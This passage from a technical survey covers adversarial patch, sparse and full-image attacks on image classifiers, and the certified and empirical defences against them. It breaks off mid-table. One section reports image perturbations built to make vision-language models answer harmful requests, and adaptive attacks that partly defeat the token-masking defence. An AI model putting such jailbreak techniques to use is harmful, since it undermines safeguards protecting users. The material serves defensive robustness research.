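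Zhong and Liu interpret the patch results as a sign that adversarially trained models struggle with unseen types of perturbation. This is true in that the training attack rarely or never produced compact blocks, but those blocks were always within the pixel limit used in training. The general sparse search failed to find them in both training and testing. A patch attack can be the better sparse attack simply because it searches a smaller, more promising part of the set of allowed perturbations.

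### From L-infinity to glasses and stickers

Wu and colleagues asked in 2019 whether models trained against full-image noise would resist attacks that someone could carry out with physical objects. They tested only digital versions of these attacks, pasting the changes into image files.

The first attack put a pattern on glasses frames covering 6.5% of a face photograph. The classifier distinguished ten people and was 98.9% accurate on its 470 test images. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained versions of this classifier at L-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The 8/255 version resisted the glasses best, but its accuracy was below 70% without an attack and fell below 40% under strong attacks. Starting at 4/255 and doubling the budget in stages preserved much more accuracy on unattacked images but protected less against the glasses. With randomized smoothing, accuracy under attack was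 below 20% and often close to zero.

The training had worked against the noise it was designed for. A model trained in stages up to 8/255 still recognised 69.4% of faces under 20 steps of full-image PGD at that budget. Wu and colleagues therefore blame the mismatch between the two kinds of attack rather than a general failure to learn robustness.

The second attack placed stickers on stop signs. After 1,000 attack steps, the ordinary model recognised 25% of the signs, and the best L-infinity-trained model recognised 42.5%. Randomized smoothing did better here, at 62.5%.

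### Training on rectangles

As a replacement for L-infinity training, Wu and colleagues proposed the rectangular occlusion attack. The attacker may put one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with almost any colours. Searching for the best pattern at every position would be too slow for training, so the attack separates the two choices:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image, a few pixels at a time, and keep the position where the model's loss is highest.
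2. Fix the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it.

A faster version uses the gradient to pick 10 or 30 promising positions and tries the grey rectangle only at those. Adversarial training then proceeds as usual, with these rectangles in place of full-image noise.

The model trained on 7 × 7 rectangles in 32 × 32 sign images recognised 90.5% of the stop signs under the sticker attack, although the stickers were several small strips in fixed places. Training on rectangles also worked clearly better than L-infinity training against the glasses, and it helped against hearts and triangles. However, it lowered accuracy on the full set of unaltered traffic signs from 98.7% to 92.5%. With the faster version, accuracy fell to 95.8%, and the model recognised 84% of the attacked stop signs.

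The stop-sign test used only 40 signs, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points. The model classified seven more signs correctly with L-infinity training than with no defence, a difference small enough that it could partly be due to chance. With rectangle training, it classified about 19 more correctly than with L-infinity training. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but 40 images of one type of sign are a narrow basis for a general claim.

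Wu and colleagues also tested universal, targeted patches on larger sets of images, with more mixed results than the headline figures. The columns give the share of the image that the patch covered.

| Images and training | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Faces, L-infinity in stages to 16/255 | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
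| Faces, 100 × 50 rectangle | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Signs, ordinary | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| Signs, L-infinity in stages to 16/255 | 96.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| Signs, 7 × 7 rectangle | 94.7% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 72.3% | 58.7% |

On signs, L-infinity training helped against patches of every size. On faces, it helped only against large patches and made the model much worse against small ones, with a drop of 32 points for patches covering 5% of the area. No simple rule about transfer from L-infinity to patches fits both datasets.

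The face model was trained on rectangles covering 10% of the image. It still performed well when the patch covered 20%, but its performance dropped by 57 points when the patch grew to 25%. A patch defence therefore depends on the patch size used in training, much as an L-infinity defence depends on its training budget.

### Transfer between positions

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) point out in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* that universal patches are a fairly weak test. They designed a separate 8 × 8 patch for each image, using CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The patch could go anywhere except the central 10 × 10 pixels, so that it would not hide the object. After each update to the patch's colours, their attack tried moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and kept the move that raised the loss most.

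This setup shows whether robustness transfers from one position to another within the patch family. The table gives robust accuracy under the strongest tests, which took the worst result from 33 runs.

| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, fixed position | CIFAR-10, optimised position | Signs, fixed position | Signs, optimised position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 1.2% |
| random colours, random position | 5.5% | 0.1% | 93.3% | 20.1% |
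| adversarial, fixed position | 36.6% | 14.9% | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| adversarial, random position | 49.0% | 36.7% | 96.6% | 83.6% |
| adversarial, optimised position | 72.1% | 54.9% | 96.7% | 89.4% |

On the traffic signs, the model trained on patches in one corner resisted almost all patches in that corner but very few elsewhere. Even training on random coloured squares gave better protection, as long as the squares had appeared in many places. Wu and colleagues' idea of training on patches the attacker can move therefore also works on another set of signs and against a stronger attack. However, CIFAR-10 models still misclassified almost half of their images under attack.

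Optimising the position may not be the best use of computing time. When Rao and colleagues gave every training method the same number of forward passes per attack, training with random positions and more steps spent optimising the colours reached 64.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.5% for fully optimised positions. On the signs, a less compute-intensive search that tried one random direction per step did best, with 89.6%.

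None of this training noticeably lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and on CIFAR-10 the error fell slightly, from 9.7% to 8.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so different from ordinary ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with normal classification. They also left half of each training batch unaltered and kept the patch away from the centre of the image, both of which probably helped.

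The adversarially trained models also resisted universal patches. One such patch, aimed at a single class, caused a 74.8% error on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 9.1% on the model trained on patches with optimised positions, only slightly above that model's error without an attack. Transfer in this direction is expected because the family of patches used in training contains the universal ones.

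### From patches back to full-image noise

Wu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, attacking their rectangle-trained models with 20 steps of full-image PGD. The ranges cover four versions of rectangle training.

| Images and budget | Ordinary | Rectangle-trained | L-infinity-trained, in stages to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2/255 | 44.0% | 33–41% | 88.1% |
| Faces, 4/255 | 1.7% | 0.4–3.4% | 83.8% |
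| Faces, 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 73.6% |
| Signs, 4/255 | 61.6% | 77–80% | 92.5% |
| Signs, 8/255 | 24.7% | 39–47% | 86.8% |
| Signs, 16/255 | 5.1% | 6–8% | 54.0% |

The conclusion that rectangle training is "largely unhelpful" against this noise is right for faces, where the training was slightly harmful at 2/255. It is too harsh for signs, where rectangle training added 15 to 18 points at 4/255 and up to 22 at 8/255, although a longer attack might shrink these gains.

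A model can classify a patched image correctly by relying on the parts the patch leaves uncovered. A face classifier, for example, may use the mouth and chin when a patch covers the eyes. Faint noise over the whole image leaves no unaltered part to rely on. This difference would explain the face results, but Wu and colleagues did not test it, and it does not explain why the sign classifier improved.

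It is less clear whether sparse-trained models resist full-image noise, because Zhong and Liu attacked theirs only with sparse and patch changes. If a model's score were linear with equal weights, moving 20 CIFAR-10 pixels across the full range would shift it as much as full-image noise at about 5/255, which suggests that sparse-trained models might resist such noise. But the same calculation predicts that a face model that withstands rectangles covering 10% of the image also withstands noise at 8/255, and that model scored 0% against such noise.

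### Training on several families at once

A defender who expects more than one kind of attack can include them all in training. The goal is then high accuracy against the union of the families, meaning the share of images that no attack from any family can break. This can be far below the accuracy against each family separately. ViT-S with the convolutional stem scored 48.1%, 50.4% and 26.7% in Singh and colleagues' three tests. Its accuracy against the union could be anywhere from zero to 26.7%, depending on how many of the same images the attacks broke.

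Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe two ways to change the training. With families Δ₁ to Δₘ, the "max" version runs one attack per family on each image and trains on whichever result has the highest loss:

min over θ of the average, across images (x, y), of [ max over i of max over δ in Δᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The "average" version trains on all m attacked images and averages their losses. Both need about m times as much computation for the attacks.

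Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the attacks within a single run of PGD. At each step, the algorithm computes a candidate move for each norm, projects it back into that norm's perturbation set, and continues from the candidate with the highest loss, so the search can switch norms partway through.

Croce and Hein (2022) reduce the computation further with quick fine-tuning. They start from a model already robust in one norm and briefly fine-tune it against L1 and L-infinity attacks, using one of the two for each batch. They leave out L2 because robustness to L1 and L-infinity attacks tends to provide robustness to attacks in the norms between them.

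For a linear score with weights w, this is easy to check. Ignoring the limits at black and white, an L1 attacker with budget ε₁ can shift the score by A = ε₁ × max|wᵢ|, and an L-infinity attacker by B = ε∞ × Σ|wᵢ|. An L2 attacker can shift it by ε₂ × √(Σwᵢ²). Since Σwᵢ² is never more than max|wᵢ| × Σ|wᵢ|:

(L2 shift)² ≤ A × B × ε₂² / (ε₁ × ε∞)

If ε₂² is at most ε₁ × ε∞, the L2 shift cannot exceed the larger of A and B, so a model that survives both the L1 and L∞ attacks also survives the L2 attack. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞ meet this condition, because ε₂² is 0.25 and ε₁ × ε∞ is about 0.38. Singh and colleagues' ImageNet budgets do not, because ε₂² is 4 and ε₁ × ε∞ is about 1.18. Even with the CIFAR-10 budgets, a deep network that survives the L1 and L∞ attacks may fail against the L2 attack, because the average of two harmless changes can be harmful.

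According to Singh and colleagues, a model trained on several norms does worse against each type of attack than a model trained for that type alone. Limited network capacity may be part of the reason, but sometimes two perturbation families conflict so directly that no model could resist both.

Suppose images of class A have one bright pixel and 1,000 other pixels that are each one colour step lighter than mid-grey. In class B, the bright pixel is black instead, and the other 1,000 are one step darker than mid-grey. A classifier that looks only at the single pixel resists all full-image noise at 4/255. A classifier that takes a majority vote of the other 1,000 resists any change to one pixel. But an image with the bright pixel and the darker background could have come from either class. A full-image attacker can produce it from class A by moving each of the 1,000 pixels two steps, and a one-pixel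 attacker can produce it from class B. One of the attackers succeeds whichever label a model gives this image, so with equal numbers of both classes, no model can exceed 50% accuracy against the union of the two attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simple statistical model of data. Photographs contain many more cues than the model does, and some of them, such as the outline of a large object, may survive both faint noise and a few altered pixels. How much accuracy a defender must give up therefore depends on the images and the budgets.

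## Defences built for patches and sparse changes

An adversarially trained model can still use every pixel, including those the attacker controls. Patch and sparse attacks leave most of the image unchanged, so a defence can classify many partial views of it, some of which contain none of the attacker's pixels. The predictions from these clean views can outvote or replace the others. If enough views agree, the defender can prove that no patch of a given size changes the label, whatever its colours.

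### The defences that Chiang and colleagues broke

Early patch defences tried to find and remove the patch, without any proof that this would work. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) dims areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because adversarial patches tend to look noisy. Digital watermarking (DW) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and blanks out areas where large gradients cluster.

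In 2020, Chiang and colleagues attacked both defences on ImageNet, placing patches only in the corners of the image. The table gives the accuracy that remained, first against an attacker who ignored the defence and then against one who took it into account.

| Patch | LGS, ignored | LGS, considered | DW, ignored | DW, considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
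| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

Chiang and colleagues attacked local gradient smoothing (LGS) by including the smoothing in the gradient calculation. The blanking step in digital watermarking (DW) has no useful gradient, so they ran it as usual on each image but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when they computed the gradient. Because these simple methods broke both defences, they turned to defences with proofs of robustness.

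### Voting over small views

Suppose a classifier labels n small crops of an image separately and outputs the most common label. A patch can touch at most m of the crops. The others contain only original pixels, so their labels cannot change.

Let v(y) be the number of votes for the winning label y on the original image, and v(z) the number for some other label z. At worst, the attacker turns m votes for y into votes for z. Label y still wins if

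v(y) − m > v(z) + m, or equivalently v(y) − v(z) > 2m

This must hold for every other label z, so the winning label must lead each one by more than twice the number of crops the patch can overlap.

For example, a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image can be cropped into vertical bands four columns wide, with one band starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge, which gives 32 bands. A patch five columns wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, so the lead must exceed 2 × 8 = 16. If the classifier labels 25 bands "cat" and 7 "dog", the lead is 18 and the label is safe, since the attacker can only shift the vote to 17 against 15. With a vote of 24 to 8, the attacker could force a tie, so the guarantee fails.

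Wider bands show the classifier more of the object but also let the patch affect more votes. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a similar problem with networks whose internal features each depend on only a small part of the image. A patch can corrupt few of these features, but each one contains little information. The best earlier certified defences classified only about 55% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80% to 90% for leading undefended models.

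Scattered pixels call for a different kind of view. In random ablation, a defence by Levine and Feizi, the classifier sees many random subsets of the pixels, with the rest hidden. If each subset has r of the image's d pixels, the share of subsets that contain at least one of k changed pixels is

q = 1 − C(d − k, r) / C(d, r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The winning label now needs a lead of more than 2q in its share of the votes. On a CIFAR-10 image with r = 50, one changed pixel affects about 5% of the subsets, and ten affect about 40%. The lead must then exceed 79 percentage points, so a vote of 90% to 10% is just enough. With 14 changed pixels, q passes one half and even a unanimous vote proves nothing. In practice the defender samples the subsets, so the proof has a small probability of error, as in randomized smoothing.

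### Masking the patch

A classifier can use much more of the image if the defence hides one region at a time. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) detects attacks this way. Against a 5 × 5 patch on a 28 × 28 MNIST image, it slides a 7 × 7 grey square across the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at each of the 484 positions. If the patch is away from the edges, nine neighbouring positions hide it completely. All nine give the correct label if the model recognises the partly hidden digit.

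The defence looks for 3 × 3 blocks of positions that agree on a label and raises an alarm if it finds blocks for two different labels. To make a wrong label win, an attacker needs at least one block for it, but the nine clean predictions form a block for the correct label, so the attack either fails or sets off the alarm. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose, which is a problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over.

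One round of masking cannot always reveal the correct label. Suppose a model predicts "cat" when a mask hides the top-left corner of an image and "dog" otherwise. The image may show a cat with a patch in that corner that makes the model predict "dog", or a dog with a patch in the bottom-right corner that makes the model predict "cat" whenever the top-left corner is hidden. The predictions are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only these predictions can be right about both images.

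PatchCleanser resolves this with a second round:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the result. The masks are large enough, and close enough together, for at least one to hide the whole patch wherever it is.
2. If all predictions agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each prediction that differs from the majority, keep its mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the resulting predictions match the first, return that label.
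4. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority label.

An image is certified if the model predicts the correct label y for every pair of masks on the original image. To see why this condition is enough, let m* be a mask that hides the patch. With m* applied, the attacked and original images are identical, so the model predicts y and still does so when any second mask is added. If y is a minority label, it therefore passes the test in step 3. Any wrong minority label fails that test, because adding m* as the second mask hides the patch and the model predicts y. If y is the majority label, all the minority labels are wrong and fail, so step 4 returns y.

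On a 224 × 224 image, 36 masks are enough to cover every position of a 32 × 32 patch, which takes up 2% of the area. The patch has 193 possible starting positions along each side, and a mask 64 pixels wide hides it at 33 of them, so six mask positions per side are enough. A certificate requires checking 666 pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If the first-round predictions on an unaltered image all agree, only those 36 predictions are needed.

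Xiang and colleagues report that PatchCleanser achieves 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. It needs only predictions, so it works with any classifier, but the classifier must handle images with large masked areas. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), PatchCleanser fine-tunes its models on images with parts cut out. That paper keeps the masking procedure and improves the training.

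*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, certified accuracy was 1.7% for a convolutional network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

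The same paper also tested actual patches. PatchCleanser with ordinary training did slightly worse than no defence (74.6% against 76.6% in one case) because the model misread the masked signs. With the new training, the two networks scored 80.9% and 85.7%. These patches targeted the undefended model, so an attacker who designed patches for the complete defence might do better. The certified figures hold for that attacker too, although each comes from a single training run and 2,000 test images.

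*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that list several objects in one image. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to a network's internal features instead of the image, so the early layers need to run only once. Each feature must then depend on only a small area of the image, or the patch would affect too many features for one mask to hide.

*CertMask* returns to a single round to reduce the number of predictions. It places its masks so that each possible patch is covered by at least k of them. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the method certifies that label. The paper reports certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's, but its argument seems to have a gap. In the example with the dog, suppose k masks hide the top-left corner. "Cat" then appears exactly k times, and the rule returns the wrong label. Full coverage guarantees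 k correct predictions but does not stop the attacker from producing k wrong ones that agree. Unless something else about the model rules this out, the extra certificates are doubtful.

PatchCleanser's certificates are also calculated from unaltered test images with known labels, whereas a deployed system may receive a camera image that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this case. It takes images whose patches fooled the original classifier and measures how many the defence both labels correctly and certifies.

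A system that only has to raise an alarm can certify more images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested patches covering 2% to 2.4% of the image on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. Its detector could certify almost every image that the classifier labelled correctly. The guarantee is weaker than PatchCleanser's, since the system may raise an alarm without giving a label.

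### Bounding every layer

The certified defence of Chiang and colleagues uses no partial views. It relies on the interval bounds from earlier, which start with a range from 0 to 1 for each coordinate under the patch. If c lists the midpoints of these ranges and r their half-widths, the outputs of a layer with weights W and offsets b lie between

Wc + b − |W|r and Wc + b + |W|r

Suppose a unit gives three patch coordinates, each ranging from 0 to 1, the weights 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1. The midpoints contribute 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the half-width is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the patch can contribute anything from −0.2 to 0.5. If the bounds after the last layer guarantee that the correct class scores higher than every other class, no patch at that position can change the label.

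The ranges usually grow too wide because the method treats units as independent. If two units copy the same pixel, their difference is always zero, but the calculation allows one to be 0 while the other is 1. To keep the ranges narrow, Chiang and colleagues train the network directly on its worst-case scores. Checking every patch position during training took 30 to 70 times as long as checking a few random ones. Checking only a few allowed a larger network, which reached 30.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 5 × 5 patch, with 47.8% accuracy on unaltered images. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

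Training on squares also helped with other shapes. For the same CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy against shapes of about 25 pixels ranged from 25.1% for rectangles to 30.7% for parallelograms. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for straight lines.

For k scattered pixels, only the first layer needs a new bound. The k largest absolute weights of each unit determine how much its value can change. The table compares the certified accuracy of this version with that of random ablation, using the figures Chiang and colleagues report.

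| Images | k | Interval bounds | Random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| MNIST | 4 | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| MNIST | 10 | 86.8% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 25.6% | 45.0% |

Random ablation used a much larger network, which probably explains part of its advantage on CIFAR-10. The two methods may also count k differently on that dataset, because the interval formula counts coordinates instead of whole pixels.

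### Dropping extreme contributions

An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so one altered pixel with a large weight can dominate the sum. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) remove the k largest and k smallest products before adding the rest. They do this only in the first layer, to stop the attacker's influence from spreading further.

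Suppose seven products are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. Their sum is 0.4, and with k = 1 the truncated sum is 0.3. If an attacker changes the 0.1 to 5, the ordinary sum rises to 5.3. The truncated sum discards the 5 and rises only to 0.6, because it now includes the 0.4 it previously discarded.

Truncation limits how much each unit can change but does not guarantee that the final label stays the same. Beliaev and colleagues combine it with adversarial training and test the result with Sparse-RS, the random-search attack described earlier. They also prove that truncated linear classifiers tolerate nearly as many changed coordinates as any classifier could. The proof applies only to a simple statistical model of two classes, and only as the number of coordinates grows very large.

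### Checking every set of pixels

For small networks, a verifier can determine exactly whether a sparse attack can succeed. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, too many to check individually. FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, therefore proves many cases at once, starting with a bound that covers a large group of pixel sets. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the group and computes tighter bounds.

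One kind of group contains every case in which at least two of the changed pixels come from a chosen trio, so a single proof covers all three pairs in the trio, whatever the other changed pixels are. If that proof fails, the verifier can fix the positions of one pair and then add further pixels one by one. If the bound still fails when all five positions are fixed, an exact solver searches for an adversarial example. Given enough time, the method either proves robustness or finds an attack.

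Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. When five pixels could change to any colour, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in an average of 75 seconds, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in an average of 151 seconds. The best earlier verifier reached 42.5% and 61.4%. These are shares of selected cases, not certified accuracies over a whole test set, and the networks are far smaller than those PatchCleanser can protect.

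### What the guarantees cover in other families

The voting proof assumes that the attacker completely controls every view that contains an altered pixel, whether that pixel changes by 1/255 or from black to white. The same certificate therefore holds for capped and uncapped patches, and a cap does not make an image easier to certify by counting votes.

This assumption also explains why the guarantee does not hold for full-image perturbations. If every pixel may change, even by only 1/255, the attacker can alter all n crops, so m = n. The proof then requires a lead of more than 2n votes, but the lead can never exceed n. Masking fails too, because no mask covers the whole perturbation. The crop classifiers may resist such faint noise quite well in practice, but to guarantee this, the defender would need a separate proof that each crop keeps its label under changes of up to ε.

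Beliaev and colleagues write that the guarantees of random ablation disappear when the attacker has no L-infinity limit. This can't be true of the certificate, which ignores how much each pixel changes. It may be true of robustness measured with attacks, which can be higher than the certified level and may depend on the size of those changes.

Certificates also transfer poorly between patches and scattered pixels. In the earlier example with a vote of 25 to 7, the proof covers any change within five neighbouring columns, or up to 160 pixels, but only two scattered pixels. Each scattered pixel touches four bands, so three can touch 12, which would require a lead of more than 24 votes, and the lead is only 18. Conversely, random ablation with 50 visible pixels can cover at most 13 changed pixels, about half of a 5 × 5 patch. FocusBranch's proof for five pixels does cover a 2 × 2 patch in any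 position.

Interval bounds can handle any of these attack families, but the calculation must start from ranges that match the attack. An L-infinity cap helps because it narrows the ranges from the first layer onwards. For a large, faint patch, the best option may be a proof that covers changes to the whole image at the same ε.

Truncation gives little protection against full-image noise. If noise raises all seven products in the earlier example by 0.1, the truncated sum still drops the same two products and rises by 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary sum. The one extreme change raised the truncated sum by only 0.3.

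### Removing or detecting attacks from several families

A defence without a proof can still work against several kinds of attack, but how well it works depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about it. *Localize and Neutralize* protects vision-language models with a method called Gradient Token Masking (GTM). The model divides an image into tokens, and GTM measures how strongly each one affects the internal signal the model uses to choose its first word. GTM then sets the most influential 5% to zero before the model answers.

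The idea came from an experiment on full-image perturbations, in which hiding a few particular stretches of tokens stopped the attack but hiding most others barely affected it. So even an attack that changes every pixel may depend on a small part of the model's input. The table shows how often the fixed-string attacks of Bailey and colleagues succeeded with and without a defence. DiffPure, the alternative in the last column, uses an image generator to clean the picture before it reaches the model.

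| Attack | No defence | GTM | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-image, 16 colour steps | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Full-image, 32 colour steps | 100% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Full-image, 64 colour steps | 100% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 80 pixels wide | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels wide | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 320 pixels wide | 48.2% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 400 pixels wide | 9.1% | 2.7% | 0% |

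The attacker did not take either defence into account in these tests. The researchers also attacked GTM directly, but with full-image perturbations meant to make a model answer harmful requests. One strategy penalised the attack for relying on tokens GTM was likely to remove. Another applied GTM at every step, so the attack could use only the remaining tokens. The success rate rose from 0.9% to 19.1% at 32 colour steps and from zero to 31.8% at 64.

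Even these figures may be too low. Without a defence, the same attack succeeded 82.7% of the time at 32 steps but only 68.2% at 64, so the search evidently missed many successful perturbations. A third strategy made no progress in 10,000 steps, which is more evidence of poor optimisation than of a strong defence. The paper reports no patch attack designed to get around GTM, so the defence's near-perfect results against patches apply only to attackers who don't know about it.

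Both defences also affect ordinary use. GTM lowered a general test score for vision-language models from 62.3 to 56.8. DiffPure distorts small text, and in one example the model added up the prices of two bottles of wine as $233.98 instead of $249.98.

A detector can look for signs of an attack rather than modify the images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of known clean ones. It measures how widely the classifier's internal features spread across the batch and how much those features change when the detector adds random noise to each image. The defender chooses the false-alarm rate, which was 5% in the experiments.

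On CIFAR-10, USAD detected every batch of ten images attacked with full-image PGD at 4/255. In batches of 50, it also caught nearly all L1 attacks and all Sparse-PGD attacks that changed between 10 and 100 pixels. The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector, and the standard iterative attacks ran for only five steps.

Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who tried to fool the classifier and lower the detector's score at the same time. At 4/255, USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. They ran this test only for L-infinity perturbations, so it is unclear how well USAD would detect sparse attacks by someone who knew about it. They report no tests on patches.

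The batches in these tests contained only attacked images. When 40 of 50 images were clean, the detection rate fell from 100% to 35%. An alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify the altered images. A harmless change in the incoming images can also trigger it. USAD could therefore help a website that receives many attacked uploads in a row, but it is poorly suited to a car that passes a single stop sign with a sticker on it.

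## What a robustness score establishes

Test results usually cover one or two perturbation families, while a defender may face others. Whether a score carries over depends on how the families overlap and on whether the score comes from a proof or an attack. For a family Δ, let C(Δ) be a model's certified accuracy, R(Δ) its true robust accuracy and M(Δ) its measured accuracy under some attack. On the same test images:

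C(Δ) ≤ R(Δ) ≤ M(Δ)

If a larger family Δ₂ contains every change in Δ₁, then also:

R(Δ₂) ≤ R(Δ₁)

### From full-image changes to capped patches

Certified robustness to full-image changes at ε implies robustness to capped patches at ε, because every capped patch change is also an allowed full-image change. Therefore, C(full-image) ≤ R(full-image) ≤ R(capped patch). If a model has certificates for 60% of the test images, at least 60% are robust to every capped patch in every position. This holds only if both limits apply to the same pixel values and the proof covers the whole defence, including any step that cleans or resizes the image.

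High accuracy under a full-image attack doesn't guarantee high accuracy against capped patches. The measured accuracy M(full-image) and the true accuracy R(capped patch) are both at least R(full-image), but either one may be larger than the other. Suppose PGD leaves a model with 60% accuracy only because the gradients round to zero. A perfect full-image attack might leave 5% and a perfect capped-patch attack 20%, so the measured 60% would be far too high as an estimate of either. If the full-image attack failed on a share s of the test images that a perfect one would break, accuracy against capped patches is at least M(full-image) − s. High measured accuracy therefore does imply high accuracy against capped patches when s is close to zero, but an attack alone can't show that it is.

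A capped-patch attack can show that a full-image attack is weak, because any successful patch perturbation is also a valid full-image perturbation at the same ε. If accuracy is lower under the patch attack than under the full-image attack at that ε, the full-image attack missed adversarial examples within its budget. This can happen because a narrower search is sometimes easier. For example, a tighter cap raised APGD-L1's success.

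### From capped patches to stronger attacks

A model that is robust to capped patches is not necessarily robust to full-image perturbations at the same ε. In the earlier linear example, no capped 50 × 50 patch could overturn a ten-point lead, but full-image noise at 4/255 could.

Trained networks can show an equally large gap. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 models trained with Sparse-PGD, and both had 0.0% accuracy against full-image changes at 8/255. Zhong and Liu's own tests had left open whether these models resist such changes. By contrast, models trained this way keep roughly 35% to 60% accuracy under strong attacks that recolour 20 pixels, and capping the change to each pixel would only weaken those attacks.

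Robustness to capped attacks does not imply robustness to uncapped attacks either. For example, a classifier might label an image by whether a single pixel is dark or light. If that pixel has the value 0.2, it stays dark after any change of up to 4/255, but an uncapped attacker can turn it white and change the label.

The same happens with leading L-infinity defences. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 model by Cui and colleagues kept 67.8% accuracy under full-image AutoAttack at 8/255. If AutoAttack missed few vulnerable images, the model is at least about as accurate when an attacker may change only 20 pixels, each by up to 8/255. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested a model from Cui's team against changes of any size to 20 pixels, and accuracy fell to 3.4%. Robustness to capped changes therefore doesn't establish robustness to uncapped ones, although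 a model that resists every uncapped change in a region also resists every capped one there.

### One location or one size

A model that resists patches in one place may fail against the same patches elsewhere. For example, a classifier that ignores the top-left corner resists every patch there, however badly it handles the rest of the image. A model's score can also be much lower against an attacker who chooses the position than at any single position. If patches at one position break 30 of 100 images and patches at another break a different 30, accuracy is 70% at each position but only 40% against an attacker who can use either.

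A patch's location can affect how well an attack works even when its picture stays the same. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes attacks that keep an ordinary picture and search only for the most harmful place to put it. Rao and colleagues observed that adversarial training shrank the part of the image where patches worked. A test at one fixed position is therefore more likely to miss the weak area of an adversarially trained model than of an undefended one, so it may exaggerate the benefit of training.

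Robustness to a larger patch carries over to any smaller patch that fits inside it, because an attacker using the larger patch could leave the remaining pixels at their original values. Robustness to a smaller patch does not guarantee robustness to a larger one. In the same paper that tested Cui and colleagues' model, a CIFAR-10 model trained against L2 changes kept 59.7% accuracy when attackers could change five pixels, 31.3% with ten and 0.0% with thirty.

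Searching over positions and sizes removes this gap but still gives only an upper bound on robustness. An attacker could try all 30,625 positions of a 50 × 50 patch and fail at each one because the search for colours was weak.

### Why the standard sparse test combines attacks

Sparse-AutoAttack is the standard test for uncapped sparse changes. It runs Sparse-RS once and Sparse-PGD twice, once with each of its two ways of updating colours. Each attack gets 10,000 steps. Zhong and Liu left out the original AutoAttack's adaptive step sizes, momentum and special loss because these did not help with sparse changes.

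*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains why one attack was not enough. A sparse attack proposes a new set of pixels and colours, then decides whether to accept it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts every one, even if it makes the attack weaker. Sparse-RS accepts only changes that help, but proposes them without using the gradient. The table shows the remaining accuracy of some of the models tested, with the better of the two Sparse-PGD runs for each.

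| Model | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Combined test | GRS |
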